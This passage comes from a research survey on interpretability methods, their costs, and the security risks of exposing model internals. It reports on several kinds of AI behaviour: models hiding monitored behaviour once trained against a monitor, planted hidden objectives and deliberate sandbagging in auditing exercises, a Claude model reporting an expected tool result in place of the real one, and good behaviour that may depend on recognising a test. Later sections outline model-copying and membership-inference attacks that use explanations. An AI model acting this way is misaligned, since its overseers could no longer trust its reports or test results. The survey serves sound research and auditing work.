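Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether adding an unnamed concept prevents leakage. Their model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, with named concepts for only two of the numbers. A model given only the true values of those concepts can score at most 0.875 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1). A jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, so it was passing information about the third number through the two named concepts. Adding an unnamed concept did not reliably fix this, because it often failed to capture the third number and the model's values for the named concepts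 still mixed information about different numbers.

Training concept scores to be uncorrelated didn't help enough either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x².

### Measuring leakage and removing it

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer that the scores add to the yes-or-no concepts:

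leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y stands for the answer, c for the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ for the scores, and H for the remaining uncertainty in bits. If zebras and tigers are equally common, knowing that an animal is striped leaves one bit of uncertainty about its species. The score removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

Parisini and colleagues compare how much a predicted concept and its true value each reveal about the answer. They do the same for pairs of concepts, and find that the two measures strongly predict how models respond when people correct their concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more intuitive test, which predicts the answer from only the concepts least related to it, once with the learned scores and once with the true values. The learned scores leak if they predict the answer better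 than the true values do.

A model can also pass these tests by not using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the measures of Parisini and colleagues to four designs, with one training run each. Three of them scored between 0.052 and 0.108 on leakage about the answer, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its low score is not evidence that the concepts explain the answer.

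The most direct fix is to train the final step on the true yes-or-no labels and round the scores when the model is in use. The zebra and the tiger then both get a 1, and the decimals can't affect the answer. On the knee X-rays, separate training alone raised the error only from 0.42 to 0.44, because the ten concepts together covered most of what mattered.

Legibility reduces accuracy much more when important concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two models that identified bird species with only 22 named concepts. The model with separately trained steps was right 47.6% of the time, while the other, which had 500 additional unnamed activations, was right 73.3% of the time.

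Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is acceptable, and often necessary, if people can still correct the concepts. He adds a term to the training goal that measures the model's error when every named concept is set to its true value. This rewards the model for relying on the named scores and storing only the missing information elsewhere. After this training, corrections improved several leaky models that had barely responded to them before. He also compared each species' five largest weights in the final step with those of a model whose steps were trained separately. On average, 4.3 of the five matched with the added term, compared with 2.0 without it. The 4.3 is about as many as two models with separately trained steps share with each other (4.5).

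The comparison of weights is less reassuring than it looks, because hundreds of small weights can add up. The unnamed activations probably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and nobody can read them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But if a model uses only rounded, named concepts, its answer follows entirely from what the user can see, even when it is wrong. That matters more to an auditor than to someone who wants to identify a bird.

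### Answers encoded in the choice of inputs

Some explanation methods train two networks together. A *selector* picks the important parts of an input and hides the rest, and a *predictor* predicts the answer from what remains. If the predictor does well, the selected parts appear to be the ones that matter.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this training can turn the selection into a code for the answer. One such method, L2X, picked a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position can tell the predictor which of the ten digits the image shows, though its brightness alone can't. For example, if the selector picks a particular corner pixel whenever the image shows a three, the predictor only has to learn that this position means three. The paper also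 proved that the training goal favours such codes under fairly general conditions. If the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and the penalty grows with the number of features selected, then the best solution never selects more than one feature.

To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to predict the digit from images with randomly hidden pixels. EVAL-X can't learn the code because it isn't trained on the selector's choices. An older test retrains the evaluator on the selector's output, but as *Don't be fooled* (2023) also points out, that evaluator can learn the code and give the method a high score. Jethani and colleagues then trained their own selector, REAL-X, using a predictor that was also trained on random selections.

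| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another jointly trained method | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a feature affecting every prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A high level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, makes heart imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the scan, and the predictor can infer the level from that choice, so the explanation omits troponin. In tests on artificial data, REAL-X always selected the feature that played troponin's role, while the jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

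Explanations can also be optimised to pass an independent evaluator, which can then stop being a useful measure. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations for film reviews from words strongly associated with the model's predicted label, without examining the model in any other way. The evaluator, EVAL-X, did not flag them at lengths of 10 to 100 tokens. EVAL-X checks whether the selected words predict the answer, and a word like "dreadful" does so whether or not the model used it.

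### Explanations that build the prediction

One response is to make the explanation part of the calculation. In the design of Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, a network computes a coefficient for every pixel of an image, and the output is

constant + sum of (coefficient × pixel).

The coefficients are the explanation. They can't be an afterthought, because the prediction is made from them.

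Lobet and Chiaromonte tested several versions on classifying simple images by whether they contained a triangle. A version with a very basic final stage classified the images accurately, but its coefficients located the triangles hardly better than chance. The network that computes the coefficients can recognise the triangle first and then raise the coefficients anywhere in the image. The sum is still correct, but a map of the coefficients doesn't show where the triangle is.

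A final stage suited to spatial patterns solved most of this problem, and showing the model the correct maps for 25 images, 3% of the training set, helped further. The models took about twice as long to train as ordinary ones. In a harder test on satellite images, a model that learned only from the total flooded area mapped the water somewhat less accurately than a model trained on hand-drawn maps.

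### Whether interpretability should shape training

Researchers found these failures because they had a test that training did not optimise, and in each case a different training goal or design reduced them. Both facts are relevant to a wider dispute about whether to train models with the same interpretability tools used to inspect them.

Those in favour argue that people can correct a fault once they can see it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from a company that sells interpretability tools, gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before its release that something felt "off". Goodfire thinks better tools might have traced this impression to specific changes in the model and their causes. Madsen and colleagues describe a cycle for Steerling-8B in which people find the concept behind a bad output, retrieve similar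 training data and correct the output by steering.

Goodfire wants to control what a model learns from each training example, an approach it calls *intentional design*. For instance, customer-service transcripts might teach a model both to be polite and to flatter. Researchers would use the model's internal features to predict both effects, then change the training step so that the model learns only the politeness. In February 2026, the company published *Features as Rewards*, by Prasad and colleagues, on using interpretability to reduce hallucinations. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach because it offers interpretable training pipelines to customers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion.

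Critics object that an interpretability tool used as a training signal is no longer an independent check on the model. Participants in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, call this use "the most forbidden technique" because optimising against a tool eventually degrades it. Experiments have found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the monitored behaviour instead of stopping it.

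Even using a tool only to select models makes it less useful for checking them afterwards. Suppose 20% of training runs produce a flawed model, and a tool catches 90% of the flawed models without ever flagging a sound one. Developers who discard every flagged model and train another will end up with a flawed one only about 2.4% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the tool passes every model they keep, so it can't help them find the flaws that remain. Training directly on the tool's output is riskier, because it pushes the model towards whatever the tool misses.

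Goodfire accepts a version of this objection. It says that if the data require a concept and researchers remove one fixed direction for it from every update, the model will eventually express the concept in another way. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that choosing which parts of an update to apply is structurally different from penalising bad thoughts, but doesn't know whether the difference is enough. Another, who takes no position on Goodfire, expects that some kinds of AI could benefit from a reward connected to interpretability tools.

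In September 2026, OpenAI said that the automated graders that score its models' work aren't given the chain of thought. Withholding it should keep the reasoning more useful to a monitor, but it also removes a training signal. If a model reaches the same correct answer twice, but its reasoning on the second attempt shows that it found the answer key, a grader given only the answers will reward both attempts equally. Rewarding answers can still change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

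### Experiments that would separate the two views

Researchers could start with copies of a model that has a known fault, such as flattery, and train them in four ways:

- with no signal from an interpretability tool;
- with a penalty whenever a probe detects flattery;
- with updates filtered as Goodfire proposes;
- on data that people have corrected after a tool showed them the fault.

They would then measure flattery on new prompts and test each model with the original probe and a second tool not used in training. If the flattery is gone and both tools still detect it reliably in other models, the signal was safe to use in this case. If the probe no longer detects flattery but the model still flatters people, training has only made the probe stop working. A new probe trained on the finished model would help show whether the information had moved to another direction or become harder to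 read altogether.

The length of training also matters, because the critics claim only that a tool degrades eventually. Repeating the experiment with longer and longer training would show how long each method keeps working and whether filtered updates outlast a simple penalty.

Flattery is a convenient test case because anyone can detect it in the output. But people most need interpretability for faults that behavioural tests miss, so a second round of experiments would have to use models with a planted behaviour whose trigger only the experimenters know.

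## What it costs to explain an existing network, and what it returns

Most developers train ordinary models, without designing them to be legible or training them against interpretability tools. Researchers try to explain these models afterwards. This leaves a model's performance unchanged, but the explanation takes computing power, storage and labour, and a method that needs less of these can often answer the same question.

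### Computing and storage

The largest published compute figures are for sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes training more than 400 of them on Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google, covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B model. This took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the figure at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Since training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, training the whole set would take one Nvidia H100 chip about 35,000 hours at half its peak speed.

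A probe takes almost no compute to train by comparison. A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each number it reads. An autoencoder with 131,072 features has two weights for each combination of a feature and one of those numbers, or about 940 million in total.

Storage was a problem of its own. Autoencoders learn from activations, and for one place in Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens produce

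8 billion × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations in total. They wanted to retrain autoencoders with different settings, and they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them with the language model. Training a single autoencoder on the 9B model without delays requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so they had several training runs share the same stream of data.

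Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers the next generation of models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first *Gemma Scope*, and the training of over a trillion parameters.

Tools that connect several layers need even more computation and memory. A *cross-layer transcoder* imitates the neuron blocks of all layers together, and each of its features can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Counting each layer paired with itself and with every later layer, a model with 10 layers has 55 pairs, and a model with 20 has 210. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that computation and parameter count grow with the square of the number of layers. By skipping inactive features, they got the computation to grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers,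 but the parameters still have to fit in memory. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports actual training times on eight H100s. The table lists these times converted to hours on one chip, along with published estimates for two larger models.

| Model explained | Training tokens | Hours on one H100 |
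|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 209 million | 41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 307 million | 141 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 billion | 210 (estimate) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 billion | 3,844 (estimate) |

Gemma 2 9B has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the 2B model, but training its transcoder takes 18 times as much computation because there are more layers, features and training text. At $3 an hour for an H100, the run would cost about $11,500. The two transcoders that *CLT-Forge* actually trained recover about 75% of the variation they are meant to imitate, so a closer match might cost more.

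One successful run also uses only a fraction of the computing time that the research takes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), training a transcoder on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B usually took about three hours on one H200, a newer chip. The listed work, including all the runs needed to compare settings and the later evaluations, adds up to about 900 to 1,000 hours. One evaluation also took 50,000 to 80,000 calls to a language model acting as judge. The paper concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that holds for other models, researchers could have found some of these features among the original neurons without training a transcoder.

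These costs are small for a company that trains frontier models, and an open release spares other researchers the expense. But the tools fit only the model they were made for. McDougall and colleagues adapted the base models' autoencoders to the chat versions, which was cheaper than starting over. A new generation of models needs a new set, and Gemma Scope 2 came out less than a year and a half after the original. Both teams note that the field has no agreed measure of how good an autoencoder is, which makes it hard to decide how much to spend on one.

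### Researchers' time

After the computation, people have to work out what the features do. Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits in their sparse models, including time to remove leftover nodes by hand and check descriptions with activation patching. They had trained those models at great expense to make this work easy, and had picked tasks that looked simple.

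Ordinary language models have more tangled circuits. Anthropic's researchers study them with *attribution graphs*, which show how the features of a replacement model influence each other and the output on a single prompt. In 2025, Anthropic said that understanding the circuits took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report getting satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in those cases, they say, the discoveries they highlight capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One reason is that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

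If each graph takes three hours and one in four is useful, a hundred useful graphs would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. The total may be lower, because researchers can abandon unpromising graphs early. But a chatbot answers far more than a hundred kinds of question, and many of its answers run to thousands of words.

Researchers automated more of this work in 2026. *MechRL* (2026) describes three steps in finding a circuit: choosing a behaviour and a way to measure it, deciding what counts as a component, and removing connections for as long as the behaviour survives. The last step can involve tens of thousands of connections, and automated methods have handled it since 2023. *MechRL* trains an agent to do it, but doesn't interpret what each remaining component computes.

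Grouping features that play similar roles has been another slow manual step. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features from their descriptions. On 100 prompts that required an intermediate step before naming a capital, the model produced a group for that step 97 times. They then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a language model flag the ones worth a person's attention. The groups received automated interpretability scores as high as those of groups made by people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Heap and colleagues found that automated scores for single features could be about as high on random networks as on trained ones.

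*ADAG* (2026) goes further, with a pipeline that traces a circuit, has a language model interpret it, and then checks the interpretation. But explaining a circuit still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which offers the first benchmark for agents that attempt it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an agent's conclusions with those of human experts on six published circuit analyses. Agreement with the experts is an unreliable measure of an agent's ability, because the experts may have missed something and the agent's language model may have been trained on their papers. So automation has made candidate explanations much easier to produce, but it has done less to reduce the work of establishing that one is right.

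### Comparisons with simpler methods

McDougall and colleagues say their release might help answer questions such as how well sparse autoencoders perform against simple baselines on practical tasks. A Google DeepMind team that included several of Gemma Scope's authors had already run one such comparison. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and tested their detectors on kinds of requests not found in the training data.

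A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, while a detector based on a single autoencoder feature did clearly worse. Detectors that combined several features fitted the training data well but lost accuracy on new kinds of requests. The researchers suspected that the autoencoders' training data contained too little chat, and training them on conversations closed about half of the gap to the probe.

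Researchers had hoped that autoencoders would discard mostly noise, so that detectors built on their features would generalise better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for this advantage in conditions where it seemed most likely, such as few training examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Across more than 100 datasets, adding autoencoder features to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

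Autoencoders have also done poorly at steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested ways to make Gemma 2 models write about a given concept while still answering the user's request in fluent text. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, the request and fluency. The benchmark took the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them made the total zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9, while steering with autoencoder features from Gemma Scope averaged under 0.2. The features were also worse at detecting concepts than a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

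Part of the steering result came from how the benchmark chose features. Amplifying a feature that is active on texts about Paris doesn't necessarily make the model write about Paris. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) chose features by their effect on the output and reported scores two to three times as high, close to those of methods that learn from labelled examples. This makes the autoencoder a reasonable steering tool, but it doesn't give a reason to train one for steering when prompting is an option.

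All these tests started from a concept that the researchers could already name, usually with labelled examples of it. A probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for, whereas an autoencoder produces a list that people can search for unexpected concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) argues that this difference explains the field's conflicting results. It is plausible that autoencoders are better suited to discovery and probes to known concepts, but a fair test has to check whether people can use an autoencoder to find something that was hidden from them.

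### Searching for planted behaviours

In an auditing exercise, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a prominent example. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scorers used in its training would reward, including invented quirks such as putting chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do.

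The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The exercise doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, where documents about reward scorers would reveal a great deal. Measuring the contribution of interpretability would require another team with the weights but not the training data.

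*AuditBench* (2026) made the comparison more systematic. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and has been trained not to confess it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Some tools use only the model's outputs, for example by having other language models write varied prompts. Others read the activations, such as the *logit lens*, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The agent performed best with tools that used only the outputs, although reading the activations sometimes helped.

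Some tools that revealed the behaviour when tested alone did not help the agent, perhaps partly because they produced too much material. The activation-oracle tool in *AuditBench* produces five descriptions at every token of 50 prompts. If the prompts average 100 tokens, the agent gets 25,000 descriptions, most of them irrelevant and some false. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) also found no clear gain from activation oracles in auditing.

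Examining models' internals was more useful in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and a second team tried to distinguish them from normal models. Outputs alone didn't help much, because the underperforming models imitated weaker models convincingly. Probes looked more promising but weren't reliable either. Briefly training a model on correct answers was the most consistent way to restore its hidden ability, but it sometimes raised normal models' scores too.

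Tests with planted behaviours probably make interpretability tools look more useful than they are. Training a model on a narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations that researchers can read easily, according to a 2025 paper, and a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave fainter ones. Designers also train the models not to confess, which puts anyone who can only ask questions at a disadvantage. The agent in *AuditBench* still did best with output-based tools, so its result is hard to attribute to planting. But the result covers only behaviours that the designers thought of, in models much weaker than those at the frontier today.

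### Use before and after release

Developers' own reports give some idea of what internal evidence adds in practice. The clearest case is in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic published in September 2025. In behavioural tests, the model's responses often included remarks that it thought it was being tested. Its good behaviour could therefore have depended on treating the situation as a test, and more tests of the same kind could not settle whether it did.

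Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations related to being tested and suppressed them by steering. Misaligned behaviour increased in some tests but generally stayed at or below the level of earlier Claude models. No conversation with the model would have revealed this. The usual doubts about interventions still apply, however, and the researchers may not have found every representation of being tested.

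The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using similar tools to investigate odd behaviour. For example, when a tool it called returned an unexpected result, the model sometimes instead reported the result it had expected. The researchers knew about this from transcripts, and the internal evidence helped them work out what was happening. Finding the cause helps in choosing a remedy, but it is a smaller contribution than finding a problem the transcripts had not revealed.

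These accounts come from the company that made both the models and the tools. Outsiders can't tell how many investigations failed, how long the successful ones took, or whether a release decision would have been different without them. A card is more likely to describe an investigation that produced an explanation than one that produced a confusing list of features.

Deployed products mostly use probes, the internal method that needs the fewest resources. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes probes that detect attempts to misuse Google's models for cyberattacks. Probes trained on short texts often failed on very long ones, so the researchers had to redesign them. A version of their work now runs in the Gemini that users talk to. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines probes with a separate classifier to block dangerous requests,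 and reports using one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier design.

Probes suit the job of monitoring conversations because they reuse activations the model already computes. If a model has 4,000 activations per token at a given layer, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications per token, whereas a separate classifier with a billion parameters needs about a billion. In a cascade, the probe checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Developers can train the probe on examples of what they want to detect, without knowing how the model represents it.

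### The opportunity cost

On tasks with a measurable outcome, prompts, probes and output-based audits have usually matched or beaten sparse autoencoders and circuits, at a small fraction of the cost. Critics can argue that the time spent on sparse autoencoders and circuits could have gone to testing models harder or building better safeguards. Researchers' time seems scarcer than compute, since a transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would cost less than a month of an experienced researcher's salary at many companies.

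Defenders reply that these comparisons come from situations where behaviour or labelled examples already reveal a lot. Barez and colleagues point out that standard behaviour-based measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. Such a model could give the same answers as a sound one on every test. A method that performs worse in every current comparison might then be the only one able to tell them apart.

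Knowing which of two methods performs better does not show how much the second would add to the first. If behavioural tests catch 90 of 100 flawed models and an internal method catches 50, the internal method might catch all, some or none of the 10 that the tests missed.

- If all 50 are among the 90, the internal method adds nothing.
- If the two methods miss models independently, the internal method finds five of the remaining ten.
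- If it works best on concealed flaws, it might find nine of the ten.

The score is 90 to 50 each time, but the internal method adds nothing in one case and prevents nearly all the remaining failures in another. Few published comparisons report how many failures both methods prevent.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining ten exist. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that audits based on outputs missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it served. This result and the sandbagging exercise support the claim that behavioural tests miss some problems. The reply is weakest on whether circuits or autoencoders can find what those tests miss. If a method struggles with flattery, where researchers can check the answer, they have little reason to trust it in cases they can't check.

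The reply is also stronger for some internal methods than for others. Probes need so few resources that the opportunity-cost argument hardly applies to them, but they need examples, and nobody has confirmed examples of a frontier model concealing a long-term goal. Autoencoders and attribution graphs don't need such examples, which is the best reason to keep funding them. Funders could test this reason by giving interpretability teams only models that have passed strong behavioural audits, some with a concealed flaw and some without. They would then count how many flawed models the teams find per month of work.

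## Security and privacy costs of exposing internals

An explanation gives its reader information about a model, and sometimes about the people whose data trained it. Someone can use this information to copy the model or learn about those people. This is a form of what Barez and colleagues call adversarial misuse. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Researchers carried out these attacks themselves, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they happen in practice.

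### Copying a model

Many companies sell a model's predictions and keep the model secret. Suppose the model is linear, with d inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers: d weights and a constant b. Each output supplies one equation, so someone who sees only outputs needs about d + 1 queries to work out the model. A gradient explanation lists the slope for each input, and in a linear model these slopes are the weights. One explanation therefore reveals all d weights, and the output that comes with it gives b. For an image with 784 pixels, that means one query instead of 785.

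Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which turn negative totals into zero. If the layer has h neurons, on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough to recover an equivalent network, regardless of the number of inputs, d. Using outputs alone takes on the order of d × h queries. Such a network is linear except where a neuron switches on or off, and there the gradient jumps by an amount that depends only on that neuron's weights.

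With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the network has about 78,500 weights. A gradient reveals 784 numbers, compared with one for an output, so any method needs at least about 100 gradients to recover the weights. This method comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. The proof assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out a hidden layer with more neurons than inputs, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

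Milli and colleagues trained copies of neural networks to match the originals' gradients as well as their outputs. Copying a network that reads handwritten digits to 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For two larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy versions of the input, gave practically no protection against copying.

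A counterfactual explanation shows a small change that would reverse a model's decision, which reveals where the model's decision boundary lies. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals produced a copy that agreed with the original model on about 93% of census records. The scores LIME and SHAP give to individual pixels were too uninformative to help copy an image classifier. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe, and that the risk depends on whether the explanation contains the information a particular attack needs.

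Withholding gradients slows copying but doesn't prevent it, because anyone who can query the model can estimate a gradient by changing the input features one at a time and watching the output. This takes about one extra query per feature. If a model is short enough to read in full, like Rudin's rule list, anyone who receives it as an explanation already has a copy. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature studies of text or language-model interfaces, so these figures are not a guide to copying a chatbot.

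### Leaks about training data

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, membership reveals a diagnosis. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations make membership inference easier. Half of the records in their tests were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

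Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to the input near those examples hardly affect the output, which means the gradient is small. A large gradient therefore suggests that a record was not in the training data. The table shows where this signal worked.

| Data | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Gradient attack beat guessing |
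|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models had memorised little, so there was little to detect. The photograph models had memorised a lot, but gradients vary so much between photographs that the signal disappeared. Integrated gradients leaked about as much as plain gradients.

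Attacks that used SmoothGrad or LIME did no better than guessing. The LIME result is weak evidence of safety, because Shokri and colleagues tested LIME on smaller training sets, where the plain gradient attack also failed on shopping records. They also think the apparent safety may reflect a flaw in both methods, which query the model on unrealistic inputs. If a model has memorised its training data, a good explanation should reflect that.

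Gradients may also add little to what a service already reveals. When Shokri and colleagues combined the explanation with the model's output and its loss, the attack did no better than when it used only the most informative of the three. Explanations add more when a service otherwise returns only a label.

Oksuz and colleagues describe a later attack that did work on photographs. It used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measured how the model's confidence changed. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of photographs outside the training data, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of those in it. But a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so explanations account for only part of the improvement.

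Explanations that show users the most influential training examples leak far more, because they display the records themselves. When Shokri and colleagues requested explanations for records in the training set, the five examples shown included the record itself 21% of the time for census data and 63% of the time for hospital data on diabetic patients. Unusual records were often more exposed. Patients under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, and their own records appeared 100% of the time. There were exceptions, such as Black people in the census data, whose own records appeared 16% of the time. These tests used simple models and about 2,000 training records.

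Publishing the features of a sparse autoencoder could cause a similar leak. If the texts that illustrate the features came from private conversations, readers would see excerpts from those conversations.

An explanation can also expose private data about the person it describes. In a linear model, the SHAP score for an input is its weight times its distance from the average. If income has a weight of 0.5, the average income is 40 and an applicant's SHAP score for income is 10, then the applicant's income is 40 + 10/0.5 = 60. Anyone who knows the model and sees the explanation can calculate that income, even if the applicant was never in the training data. For more complicated models the reconstruction is only approximate, but researchers have demonstrated it on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

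#### Language models

Attackers can often test whether a text was in a language model's training data without seeing the model's internals. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used only generated text. They gave a model the start of a passage and measured how much its continuations overlapped with the real one. The method worked less well on more recent models such as GPT-4o. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that some services return for each token. It finds the clearest signs of memorisation where the model's top prediction is wrong.

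*AttenMIA* (2026) instead looks inside the model, searching attention patterns for signs that an example was in the training data. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) measures separately how much of this membership information a model's layers contain and how much reaches the output. Ordinary fine-tuning changed both. Membership tests based on reinforcement learning mainly changed how much reached the output, which suggests that the layers can hold information about training data that normal outputs don't show. If so, access to activations would add to the risk. Measuring how much would require running the same attack with and without that access, and Oksuz and colleagues note that many studies of explanations change several things at once.

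### Explanations that change while the output stays the same

An attacker may want to mislead someone reading an explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly. The network's output stayed almost the same, but the saliency map now matched the one for a photograph of a cat. They repeated this with 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and the classification never changed.

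The reason is geometric. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient points at right angles to it. Moving along the contour leaves the output unchanged, but where the contour bends, the gradient turns. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for gradients scaled to length 1,

change in explanation ≤ largest curvature × distance moved along the contour.

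The contours of f(x, y) = x² + y² are circles. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the gradient by about half a degree, while moving the same distance along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 57 degrees. In a network whose neurons set negative totals to zero, the contours consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the gradient changes direction abruptly.

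Their defence smooths out the kinks. It computes the explanation from a copy of the network in which each neuron applies

(1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

to its total x, instead of replacing negative totals with zero. The limit on how much an explanation can change shrinks in proportion to β. With β around 1, the manipulated images got roughly their original maps back, and the maps were much harder to manipulate even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. It needs only one pass forward and one back through the network, while SmoothGrad, which protected about as well, typically needs 10 to 50.

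Smoothing makes the explanation less faithful, though, because it describes a somewhat different network from the one that made the prediction. At x = 0, for example, the original neuron outputs 0 and the smoothed one outputs 0.69 when β = 1. The manipulated map, by contrast, is the correct gradient at the altered image. The network really is that sensitive there, so an engineer studying this sensitivity should look at the unsmoothed map.

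A model's owner can also manipulate explanations by changing the model. For example, the owner of the earlier network that computes 2a + 0b, where a is age, b is experience and the two are always equal in the data, could replace it with 0a + 2b. The gradient would then point to experience instead of age, although every applicant in the data would get the same decision as before. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalizes this argument. Real data usually occupy a thin region of all possible inputs, and by retraining the model, its owner can change its slopes in directions that lead out of that region almost at will. An auditor therefore can't rely on gradients alone when the company under audit controls the model.

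### What defences cover, and what they cost

Each defence closes some routes and leaves others open. This table follows the assessment by Oksuz and colleagues.

| Defence | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training with differential privacy | Individual training records | The model itself, and the inputs of people who receive explanations |
| Clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations | Whatever the designers tested it on | Explanations that attackers estimate from outputs |
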